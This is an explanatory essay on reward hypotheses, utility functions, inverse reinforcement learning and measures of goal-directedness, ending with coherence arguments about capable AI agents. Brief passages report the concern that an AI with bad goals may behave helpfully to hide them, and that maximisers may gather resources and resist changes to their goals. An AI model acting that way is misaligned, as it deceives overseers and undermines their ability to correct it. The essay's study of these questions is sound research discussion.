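In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, a designer usually sets a goal by giving the program a number, called a *reward*, at each step. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of these rewards. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state of the world and the program's action.

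Here a policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. For any single policy, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. But if the designer wants to accept several policies and reject the rest, there may be no Markov reward that does this.

Suppose a robot car on an empty island drives along a coast road and then a hill road. Its owner doesn't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side on both. Write c for the rewards on the coast road and h for those on the hill road:

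| Coast road | Hill road | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | c(left) + h(left) | Yes |
| Right | Right | c(right) + h(right) | Yes |
| Left | Right | c(left) + h(right) | No |
| Right | Left | c(right) + h(left) | No |

As with the drinks in the two cafés, the two acceptable totals add up to the same number as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals can't both be higher than the unacceptable ones. If the owner sets the rewards so that both acceptable policies are optimal, the mixtures are optimal too. Giving the hill road less weight doesn't help, because it shrinks both h terms equally.

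Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, used an example with this structure to prove that no Markov reward captures certain sets of policies, certain rankings of policies and certain rankings of sequences of events. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever that is. They proved that such cases exist in some environments. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the theorem informally as if it held in every finite environment. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, the designer can give a reward of 1 to every acceptable action and 0 to the rest.

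The answer also depends on how strictly the rewards have to match the owner's wishes. Suppose she accepts everything except driving on the right on both roads. No Markov reward makes the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse. But if the three only have to score higher than the fourth, she can give a reward of 1 for each road driven on the left, and the four policies total 2, 1, 1 and 0.

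To find out how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, Markov rewards captured some of the sets but not all. The rewards captured fewer sets when the policies within a set differed more. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both. So a reward function that fits someone at work might fail at home, even if a different one fits her there.

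The car's owner can solve her problem by changing what counts as a state. If the state includes the side the car last drove on, she can assign a utility of 1 to staying on that side and 0 to switching. A utility function over histories also works, because the history of a trip includes both choices.

The same point applies to the woman who wants jam after peanut butter and peanut butter after jam. Suppose the state is just the two jars in front of her. If one spread has the higher reward, she should eat it every day. If the rewards are equal, any sequence of lunches is as good as hers. So no Markov reward singles out her behaviour unless the state includes her last sandwich. No utility function over outcomes fits the machine with three menus, but a Markov reward does, because the menu is part of its state.

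### The extra condition for Markov rewards

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They start from an agent's preferences over gambles on histories. If these satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some utility function u over histories represents them. We can then define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises u. Any such utility function can therefore be written as a sum of rewards, as long as each reward may depend on the whole history.

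Markov rewards require a fifth axiom, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a single step (an observation and an action), and let A and B be two ways things might go afterwards. The axiom says that putting t first multiplies the strength of the preference between A and B by some number γ(t) between 0 and 1:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

The step may make the agent care less about what follows, but it can't reverse a preference. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are Markov rewards r with

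u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A).

The proof assistant Lean has checked this theorem.

The car's owner breaks the fifth axiom. Let A be driving on the left on the hill road and B be driving on the right there. If the car has already driven on the left on the coast road, she prefers A, so u(A) must be greater than u(B). If it has driven on the right, she prefers B, so u(A) must be less than u(B).

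Bowling and colleagues don't think Kahneman and Tversky's experiments count against the reward hypothesis, because a person's goals are different from what she does to pursue them. That is a reasonable defence of rewards as a way to state goals. But it also means the theorem is no evidence that humans have reward functions, since it applies only to someone whose preferences already satisfy the five axioms.

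### Goals that need more than one number

Some goals combine an aim with a limit. Suppose a woman wants to enjoy her food as much as possible while keeping her expected intake at or below 2,000 calories a day:

| Plan | Expected calories | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain day | 2,000 | 1 |
| Feast | 2,400 | 3 |
| Fast | 1,500 | 0 |
| Coin flip: plain day or fast | 1,750 | 0.5 |
| Coin flip: feast or fast | 1,950 | 1.5 |

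She prefers the plain day to the feast because the feast is over the limit. But she prefers the coin flip with the feast to the coin flip with the plain day, since both coin flips are within the limit. This violates independence, so no utility function over days makes her an expected utility maximiser. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such goals can also violate continuity.

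*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that the goals of living things have this form, so no single reward can capture them. The paper grants that having several needs is not enough to show this, because one number can combine hunger and thirst, and the state can include how much each currently matters. The argument depends on the limit applying to an average, which seems doubtful for many needs. An animal that starves in a bad winter gains nothing from having had enough food on average. If the woman's limit applied to what she eats each day, a utility function could give every day above 2,000 calories a very low number.

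One can also use several rewards at once. Miura proved, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards picks out that set. For the car, suppose the first reward is +1 for using the left on the coast road and −1 for using the left on the hill road, and the second is the reverse. If the owner requires both totals to be at least 0, the car has to stay on one side. But if the limits apply to averages, as the calorie limit did, a coin flip between the two mixtures also passes, although the car would always change sides. The coin flip falls outside Miura's result, which covers only policies that don't randomise.

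*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies an agent for which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe option. The agent violates continuity, like the patient who put length of life before money. The paper shows that a pair of numbers for each option can represent such preferences. The agent compares options by the first number, which concerns safety, and uses the second only to break ties. In one example, a robot gives up a high reward to avoid a 10% chance of disaster, but takes the higher reward when both routes are equally safe.

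Abel and Ho list ten alternatives to the usual Markov reward and classify eight of them as able to express more. But at least two of the eight also fail to express some things that Markov rewards can. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares many such methods by the rankings of policies they can produce. Temporal logic, which states goals such as "eventually reach A", can accept the car's two consistent policies and reject the mixtures. However, if neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, it can only sort policies into two groups, while Markov rewards can rank three or more. Average reward per step, the other exception, can't produce some rankings that Markov rewards can, because an average over an endless life ignores anything that happens only once.

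### Computable utility functions

Even if the utility function must be computable, every computable agent whose history determines its actions still has one, because the repaired version of Dewey's function is computable. But the requirement excludes some preferences, as Abram Demski argued in 2020 in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*.

In Demski's example, an agent has a button, and a history is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. Suppose a program could calculate the utility of any endless history to within 1. Given the history in which the agent never presses the button, the program must give an answer close to −10 after reading only finitely many days, say the first 1,000. If the agent instead first presses the button on day 1,001, the program reads the same 1,000 days and gives the same answer. The right answer is now 10, so no such program can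 exist.

The argument shows that every computable utility function is continuous, in the sense that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the utility. Making the button press worth less the later it happens would give a continuous function, but it would describe an agent who wants the button pressed soon rather than one who wants it pressed eventually, no matter when.

Demski's solution is to drop the function over complete histories. In a theory developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, an agent assigns values directly to propositions, such as "I will press the button one day". If she thinks this has probability p, its prospects are worth 10p − 10(1 − p). Suppose she gives a probability of ¼ to pressing on day 1, ⅛ to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves ½ for never. At the start her prospects are worth 0. After one day without a press, p falls to ⅓ and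 they are worth about −3.3, and after two days p is ⅕ and they are worth −6. She can calculate all of this, although nobody can compute the utility of a complete history. (If she has nothing to gain by waiting, she will press at once.)

Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions like this one. A reviewer on LessWrong replied that the post doesn't explain how an agent would form such propositions or revise the values it assigns to them, and doubted that we need uncomputable utility functions.

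The reviewer's doubt seems right for preferences about a person's own life, since a program can look up the utilities in a finite table. But people also care about what happens after they die. Someone may want humanity never to die out, and a program that has read a million years of survival can't rule out extinction later. Demski is right that a reasonable preference can lack a computable utility function over histories of the world. We couldn't tell from a person's behaviour that they had such a preference, since whatever they do in their lifetime also maximises a computable function over their own history.

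A utility function that isn't continuous may also be impossible to maximise. In the earlier example, pressing the button on day n is worth 1 − 1/n, so pressing it a day later is always better. Demski's function isn't continuous either, but an agent can maximise it by pressing the button on any day.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that a continuous utility function always has an optimal policy. To see why, take a series of better and better policies. If the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, infinitely many of these policies agree about the first day. Infinitely many of those also agree about the second day, and so on. Together, these agreements define a policy, and continuity makes it at least as good as every policy in the series. For the button worth 1 − 1/n, the series is "press on day 1", "press on day 2" and so on. These policies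 agree on waiting for longer and longer, so the resulting policy is never to press. It earns nothing, because the utility function is not continuous and drops from nearly 1 to 0.

Every computable utility function is continuous, so it has an optimal policy, but an agent may not be able to work out how good that policy is. The paper proves that if the utilities are also never negative, and the agent expects the worst wherever its theories make no prediction, a program can produce estimates of the best achievable expected utility that rise towards the true value. The proof provides no way to tell how close the estimates are.

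### Utility functions that an agent can maximise in time

Maximising a computable function may still take longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists usually call a problem *tractable* if some program can solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If the time grows with the square of the length, doubling the length quadruples the time. If the time doubles with each extra item in the question, 50 more items multiply it by about 10¹⁵.

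An agent maximises its constructed utility function by following its own rule, so if the rule is tractable, maximising the function is too. This doesn't extend to agents with intractable rules. For example, an agent that plays perfect chess on boards of any size is computable, but no program can play this way in polynomial time. A utility function that only this agent's behaviour maximises is just as hard to maximise, because any program that maximised it quickly could also play perfect chess quickly.

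A more useful question is whether people could maximise a utility function over outcomes. *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, 2010) examines this question for shoppers. Some utility functions over baskets of goods are very hard to maximise within a budget. A shopper who can take or leave each of 50 products has about 10¹⁵ possible baskets. Critics of economists have used this difficulty to question whether real consumers could be maximising anything.

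Echenique and his co-authors proved that if any utility-maximising consumer could have made a given list of purchases, so could one whose utility function is easy to maximise. Their standard of "easy" is strict, since the number of arithmetical steps may not depend on the size of the prices and quantities. The result resembles Afriat's theorem, which also replaces whatever function the shopper may have with a well-behaved one. So if a shopper's purchases satisfy GARP, we can't object that she would have needed an impossible amount of calculation. But the result is about fitting a finite list of purchases, not about what the shopper would do with every possible budget.

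Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, reached a very different conclusion by imposing stronger requirements. Camara considers a person who chooses between gambles that affect many things at once, such as the income from each of her investments. This person maximises the expected value of a continuous utility function, and a program must be able to reproduce her choices in polynomial time for menus of any size. Some of these menus let her make each decision separately, although the best choice in one may depend on the others.

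Suppose she is also indifferent to swapping the income from one investment with the income from another. If P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture which implies that many important problems have no fast solution, Camara proves that her utility must be a sum with a separate term for each investment:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

She then chooses as if she considered each investment alone, a habit that economists call *narrow choice bracketing*.

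This is a severe restriction. Suppose she cares only about her total income. Her utility is a sum of separate terms, so an extra pound from one investment adds the same utility however much the others pay. Since only the total matters, an extra pound must then add the same utility whatever her total income is. She must therefore be indifferent between £100 for certain and an even chance of £200 or nothing, which most people aren't. She can be cautious if her utility is the sum of the square roots of the separate incomes, but then she doesn't care only about the total. She would rather have £100 from each of two investments (10 + 10 = 20) than £200 from one of them (about 14.1).

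If we drop the assumption about swapping and adopt a stronger conjecture, a tractable expected utility maximiser may let some decisions depend on others, but only to a limited extent. In Camara's example, a person's need for sunscreen and for a winter coat depends on where she lives. She can decide separately about sunscreen and coats for each place she might live, and then choose where to live. Camara calls this *dynamic choice bracketing*, and proves that tractable expected utility maximisers always choose as if they bracketed their choices this way.

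Camara proves that for many goals without this simple structure, no tractable method of choosing that satisfies the expected utility axioms can guarantee any fixed share of the best achievable result, however small. Other tractable methods can guarantee a substantial share, such as half, but they violate the axioms. Some are greedy, which means taking whatever looks best at each step, and others are partly random. Someone who uses one of these methods is pursuing her goal sensibly, but she isn't maximising the expected value of any continuous utility function over these outcomes. People's violations of the axioms might therefore sometimes be a good response to limited time. The theorem doesn't show that this explains the Allais choices, though, since each of those involved only two simple gambles.

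Camara points out that anyone who could make the choices the theory calls intractable would be extremely useful, because scientists and companies could translate their hardest problems into menus and ask her to choose. But tractability concerns how the time needed to choose grows as menus get longer. A person with five investments may be able to compare every combination, so these theorems don't rule out any particular utility function for her. They do make it hard to believe that she would maximise the same function however many investments she had.

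In the table below, each agent's history determines its actions, and the row on gambles assumes the conjectures that Camara relies on.

| What the utility function must be like | Does every computable agent have one? |
|---|---|
| Any function over histories | Yes |
| A sum of rewards that may depend on the whole history | Yes |
| A sum of rewards that depend only on the current state and action | No. The woman who alternates spreads has none, unless the state includes her last sandwich |
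| A computable function over histories | Yes |
| A function over histories that an agent can maximise in polynomial time | No. Only agents whose own rules run in polynomial time have one |
| A function over baskets of goods that always increases with more, and that a shopper can maximise in polynomial time | No. A shopper's purchases fit one exactly when they satisfy GARP, as they would without the time limit |
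| A continuous function over many-part outcomes whose expected value a person can maximise in polynomial time on menus of any size | No. Only people who choose as if they bracketed their decisions have one |

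## Attempts to recover a utility function from behaviour

If every person has a utility function, researchers should be able to find it, or at least narrow it down, by watching what the person does. Machine learning researchers call this task *inverse reinforcement learning*. A program starts with a record of behaviour and searches for rewards that would explain it, instead of searching for the policy that earns the most reward.

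Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early methods for inferring rewards from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to teach machines skills by demonstration, and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they looked for rewards instead of copying the behaviour because rewards are often a much shorter description. For example, a driver who wants to arrive quickly without hitting anything has the same goal on every road, but repeating her steering from one road would not work on another.

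Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally. Even so, far too many reward functions fit the agent's behaviour. One is a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that papers often use this example to show that the problem has no unique answer.

Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among the candidates. One rule picks the rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which excludes the constant reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains another, which penalises large rewards so that only a few states have any reward. These rules select a reward function, but they reflect the researcher's preferences about reward functions and are not evidence about the agent.

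More data removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose a woman turns left out of her front door every morning and arrives at a bakery. Her behaviour fits either a reward of 1 for being in the bakery or a reward of 1 for turning left. If roadworks then mean she can reach the bakery only by turning right, we can tell from her next trip which is correct. The 2026 survey cites a proof that rewards fitted in several sufficiently different environments will also work in new ones, even if the data don't determine the rewards exactly. But if she might also make mistakes, watching her in more places may not help.

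### Separating goals from mistakes

The three-year-olds Sotala describes often point at the tray with five treats, although pointing at it gets them the two treats on the other tray. An observer who assumes perfect planning has to conclude that they prefer two treats to five. An observer who allows for mistakes has to infer both a child's reward function and her *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward function into actions, from a single record of her behaviour.

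Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the record can't separate the two. Take a child who always points at the fuller tray. Each of these pairs produces exactly her behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Perfect: do whatever earns the most | 1 for pointing at the fuller tray, 0 for the other |
| Indifferent: point at the fuller tray, whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |
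| Perverse: do whatever earns the least | −1 for pointing at the fuller tray, 0 for the other |
| Impulsive: point at the treats you would most like to have | 1 for each treat received |
| Reversed impulsive: point at the treats you would least like to have | −1 for each treat received |

Most adults would choose the fourth pair. Mindermann and Armstrong call the first three *degenerate*, and one can construct them for any behaviour. The reward function in the first row is Tyler's constructed utility function.

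Anyone who wants to help the child has to choose between these pairs. A robot that picked trays for her would get her five treats if it maximised the fourth reward function, but only two if it maximised the first or the fifth.

Watching her for longer won't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong add a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy a helper follows, it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall under some reward function that the observer can't rule out.

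### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and show that the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest:

1. Given any pair that fits, a program can recover the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. The behaviour therefore takes at most a few more lines to describe than the pair does.
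2. Given the behaviour, a few more lines produce any of the degenerate pairs.
3. So each degenerate pair is at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits.

The fifth pair in the table is the fourth with both parts reversed, so it is about as complex. An observer who relies on simplicity can therefore hardly distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

The number of lines needed depends on the programming language. One could even design a language in which a single symbol stands for the correct pair. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a language in which the steps above are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

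They also think that the pair most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A record of behaviour contains the prices they offered, but a sensible pair also has to specify how much of each price was due to the digits, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures judge such matters differently, and the same person may change her mind about what was rational.

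Mindermann and Armstrong present this last claim as a conjecture. The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on it and would be enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity.

They conclude that an observer needs what they call *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. There may still be a fact about what the child wants. The theorem treats a planner only as a rule that maps rewards to actions, so it doesn't cover evidence about how her brain arrives at a choice.

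### The assumption that people choose better options more often

Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming one particular planner. They suppose that people make random mistakes, and that worse options are less likely to be chosen:

P(c) = exp(β × u(c)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × u) over all the options.

Here u is the utility of an option, or its expected utility if chance is involved. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she picks the best option more reliably. This model is called *Boltzmann rationality*, after a formula in physics. Researchers also use it to train AI systems on people's comparisons between two outputs.

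Suppose a woman takes jam over honey 88% of the time. The formula gives β × (u(jam) − u(honey)) = ln(0.88/0.12), which is about 2. A constant utility function no longer fits, because it predicts she takes each spread half the time. For sequences of choices, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002. By this theorem, if the environment is known, the only remaining ambiguity is the kind in the bakery example, where one can move a reward from a place to the step that leads there.

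When utilities depend only on the options, the model can fail badly. Tversky's first participant usually chose gamble a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. With β set to 1, the formula converts these choice frequencies into utility gaps of 1.10, 1.73, 1.39 and 1.73. These gaps put a 5.95 above e, so the model predicts that the participant would choose a over e 99.7% of the time, but the participant usually chose e.

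*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when utilities may depend on the whole situation, the Boltzmann model fits any policy that gives every action some chance. To get an exact fit, one can set β to 1 and make the utility of each action the logarithm of its probability. For example, an agent that takes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time fits if A has utility ln 0.7 = −0.36 and B has ln 0.3 = −1.20, although the agent can't be the only maximiser of a utility function over histories. This adapts the constructed function to agents that choose at random. The paper warns that if people don't really choose in the way the model assumes, the fitted rewards may not be their own.

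Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the related criticism that people's mistakes are often systematic. If a three-year-old points at the fuller tray 80% of the time, the formula implies that two treats are worth ln 4 = 1.39 more to her than five. More data would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

Researchers could add known biases to the model, but they may not know all of them. Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed learning people's biases from data along with their preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem still applies to this approach unless there is some limit on what the biases can be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming *resource rationality*, meaning that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. For instance, a habit can be a sensible way to avoid the effort of planning. They think this assumption may work where a preference for simplicity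 fails.

It might, but what excludes the perverse planner is the assumption that people are trying to get what they want. Limited resources can't exclude it, since finding the worst action takes as much work as finding the best. The assumption is reasonable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues openly count its normative appeal in its favour, but it is the kind that Mindermann and Armstrong said an observer would have to make.

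Beliefs cause a similar problem. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day may expect rain, or may just like carrying it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much we can infer from an agent's behaviour about its beliefs, and therefore about what it might do when circumstances change.

Research on making AI systems follow human values still relied heavily on utility functions when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote their critique. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers in this field, published between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 87% used utility maximisation, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% never defined or described values. The first figure is somewhat inflated because the sample came from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training on human feedback, a method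 that has utility maximisation built in. The papers are also too old to show whether the critique changed researchers' practice.

### Whether a goal shortens the description

Since some utility function always fits, one could say that an agent has a utility function to the degree that the function describes the agent briefly. One of Tyler's critics on LessWrong used this idea against him, comparing utility functions to the crystal spheres that astronomers once used to explain the motion of the planets. Spheres can reproduce the motions, but they require more information than Newton's theory does. The critic thought that predicting a person from a utility function would likewise require more information than using a list of her interests and tolerances. Tyler answered that utility functions can model any computable agent, and the critic replied that this was why they were a poor model of people.

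The constructed function doesn't settle the argument, because it is always about as long as the shortest other description of the agent. A utility function over outcomes could be shorter, but neither Tyler nor the critic tested whether people have one that short.

Ronny Fernandez developed the idea in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Fernandez considers a robot that only twitches. A program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict its behaviour. So would a program that models the whole world and picks the action that maximises a utility function, with 1 for the actual results of the twitching and 0 for any others. The second program is longer and predicts no better. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it works by modelling it as an expected utility maximiser.

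Fernandez also suggests a looser test, based on whether treating the system as a maximiser is the most practical way for a particular observer to predict it. Shah objected that, for many people, the best way to predict a laptop is to imagine that it wants something. The first test avoids this problem but is hard to apply. As another commenter pointed out, anyone who understands a system's behaviour well enough to compare the two programs can probably answer their questions about the system directly.

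Comparing two devices shows what the test measures. One is a thermostat that distinguishes 1,024 temperatures. The other responds to the same temperatures, but its maker fixed each response in advance by tossing a coin.

| | Described directly | With a constructed utility function | With a goal for the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A short rule, plus 10 bits for the switching point | The same, plus a few lines | A short goal, plus 10 bits for the target and a model of what heating does |
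| Random table | About 1,024 bits | The same, plus a few lines | About 1,024 bits or more |

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten bits pick out one temperature from 1,024. The random table almost certainly has no short description of any kind. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables but fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one table in 1,000 has a description that short. A utility function that singles out the table's responses cannot be much shorter either.

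The thermostat is a borderline case. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take the example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and note that a thermostat's rule and its goal are about equally simple to describe. For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the goal is much simpler. One of its networks plays well without looking ahead, and a direct description of that network is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. But an observer has to be good at Go to predict a move from the goal.

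### Agents and devices on a grid

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. An observer watches something move around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. If it is a *device*, its next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it. If it is an *agent*, it is heading for one of the balloons, though it may make mistakes. The observer starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule:

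P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) ÷ [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

The less probable a description makes the moves, the more bits it takes to record them using that description. Converted into bits, some of the results are:

| Movement | Plain list of moves | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles, 25 steps | 50 | 26 | 54 |
| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route, 66 steps | 132 | 121 | 104 |
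| At random, 100 steps | 200 | 204 | 208 |

The circles are much easier to describe as the work of a device. The roundabout walk is easier to describe as the work of an agent, although it took 66 steps and the shortest route was 36. Neither description of the random moves beats a plain list, which was also true of the random table. The observer still ends up 92% sure that the random mover is a device, so a high probability doesn't mean the winning description is good.

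Another trajectory headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. Describing it as an agent with a single goal took 133 bits, while describing it as a device took 93. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the agent description took 44 bits. A changing goal may model people better than a fixed one, because their preferences seem to drift during experiments. But someone whose goals change in this way doesn't have one fixed utility function over outcomes.

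These results depend on the small set of goals and rules that the observer considers. If the observer considers every possible program, comparing the agent and device descriptions becomes much less informative. A device's program may contain a complete simulation of an agent, so, as Orseau and colleagues note, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of a general-purpose simulator. Similarly, the constructed function lets the observer describe any device as an agent with a few extra lines. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, and they accept that the answer depends on the observer.

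### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict an agent by assuming that it pursues a given utility function. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, uses the Boltzmann formula. For a single decision with n possible actions,

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P(action) − ln(1/n)].

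P(action) is the formula's probability for the action the agent took, and 1/n is that action's probability under a random guess. For a sequence of decisions, one adds the terms, and each action's utility includes what the agent can expect later.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best choice of β makes the formula predict 80% too. The score is then

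0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

The measure works only if the researcher restricts what the utility function may depend on. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a flexible enough function of its own actions, so they usually leave the actions out. The machine with three menus takes A over B, B over C and C over A. If the utility function is over histories, and so may depend on both the menu and the choice, the machine scores 0.69, the maximum. If the function is over outcomes, and so may depend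 only on the letter, the machine scores exactly 0, because any difference in utility between the letters that makes one of its choices more likely makes another less likely, and the losses outweigh the gains.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a goal while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. They made the goal between one and four squares long and calculated the best policy each time. They then scored that policy against the actual rewards, and against the best utility function that a neural network could find:

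| Length of the goal | Score for the actual rewards | Score for the function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With longer goals, a function that rewarded only the nearest goal squares predicted the robot better than the function it was maximising, because the robot always went to those squares. (In the first row, the search did worse than the actual rewards because it doesn't always find the best function.) A researcher who fitted a utility function to a person this way could also predict her behaviour well and still be wrong about what she wants.

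In a second experiment, the robot made some of its moves at random. The score of the recovered utility function fell from 26.1 with 10% random moves to 2.9 with 50% and about 0.1 with 90%. The measure can rarely be applied to people, because the researcher has to be able to run other policies in the same environment. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different parts of the grid. And a low score may only mean that the researcher left out what the agent cares about.

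Prediction is still the fairest of these tests to apply to people, because it allows for their mistakes and can provide evidence against their having a utility function. Peterson and colleagues ran a test of this kind using neural networks, and found evidence against a utility function over gambles.

Some researchers doubt that there is anything objective to measure. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both behavioural tests and attempts to find goals inside a system, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a system's internal representations as well as its behaviour. An AI system with bad goals may behave helpfully to serve those goals, so good behaviour is weaker evidence about the goals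 of more capable systems.

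## What having a utility function predicts about an agent's conduct

Some AI researchers have used utility functions to predict how very capable machines will behave. They assume that a capable agent won't keep making choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. They then argue that an agent that avoids all such choices acts as if it maximises expected utility. Arguments for this step are called *coherence arguments*. The researchers conclude that such an agent will pursue its goals consistently, and that it may be dangerous if those goals are even slightly wrong.

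### Yudkowsky's money pump

The best-known version comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. It begins with someone whose tastes in pizza toppings run in a circle. Yudkowsky has since told the story with fruit. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. She starts with an apple and ten cents, and a trader makes her three offers:

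| Trade | She hands over | She receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and 1 cent | Cherry | 9 cents |
| 2 | Cherry and 1 cent | Banana | 8 cents |
| 3 | Banana and 1 cent | Apple | 7 cents |

She has the apple she started with and is three cents poorer. This is a *money pump*. Her strategy was *dominated*, meaning that another one (refusing every trade) would have been better in some way she cares about and worse in none. Any of the six ways of ranking the three fruits would have prevented this loss, so the argument gives no reason to choose one ranking over another.

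The same reasoning applies to quantities. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then sells one orange for two apples and another for three. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, the second only if it is worth no more than two, and the third only if it is worth no more than three. She ends up with five apples and one orange, having lost three apples and gained nothing in return.

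Suppose a hospital administrator with a fixed budget can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves 100. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the other two, he saves one life when $110,000 would have saved 103. If he is saving as many lives as he can, he will fund options that cost less than some fixed price per life and turn down those that cost more, at least when each option is small compared with his budget.

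Yudkowsky says that the administrator doesn't need to have a price in his head. He also admits that perfect consistency usually takes too much computing to achieve. But he thinks we should expect a machine much cleverer than we are to look consistent to us, because we probably won't be able to spot the mistakes it still makes.

### Shah's twitching robot

Rohin Shah (2018) replied with the constructed utility function in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. A robot that does nothing but twitch is a perfect maximiser of a utility function over histories that gives 1 to each twitch and 0 to anything else. An agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" perfectly maximises a similar function, and so does one that follows a table of responses filled in at random.

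None of these agents seems to be pursuing anything, and no money pump could show that they fail to maximise utility, because whatever trades they make get the highest possible utility. Researchers worry that maximisers will gather resources and resist changes to their goals, but the twitching robot does neither. Shah concluded that these worries are about *goal-directed* agents, a term he left to intuition, and that fitting a utility function to an agent is not enough to show that it is goal-directed.

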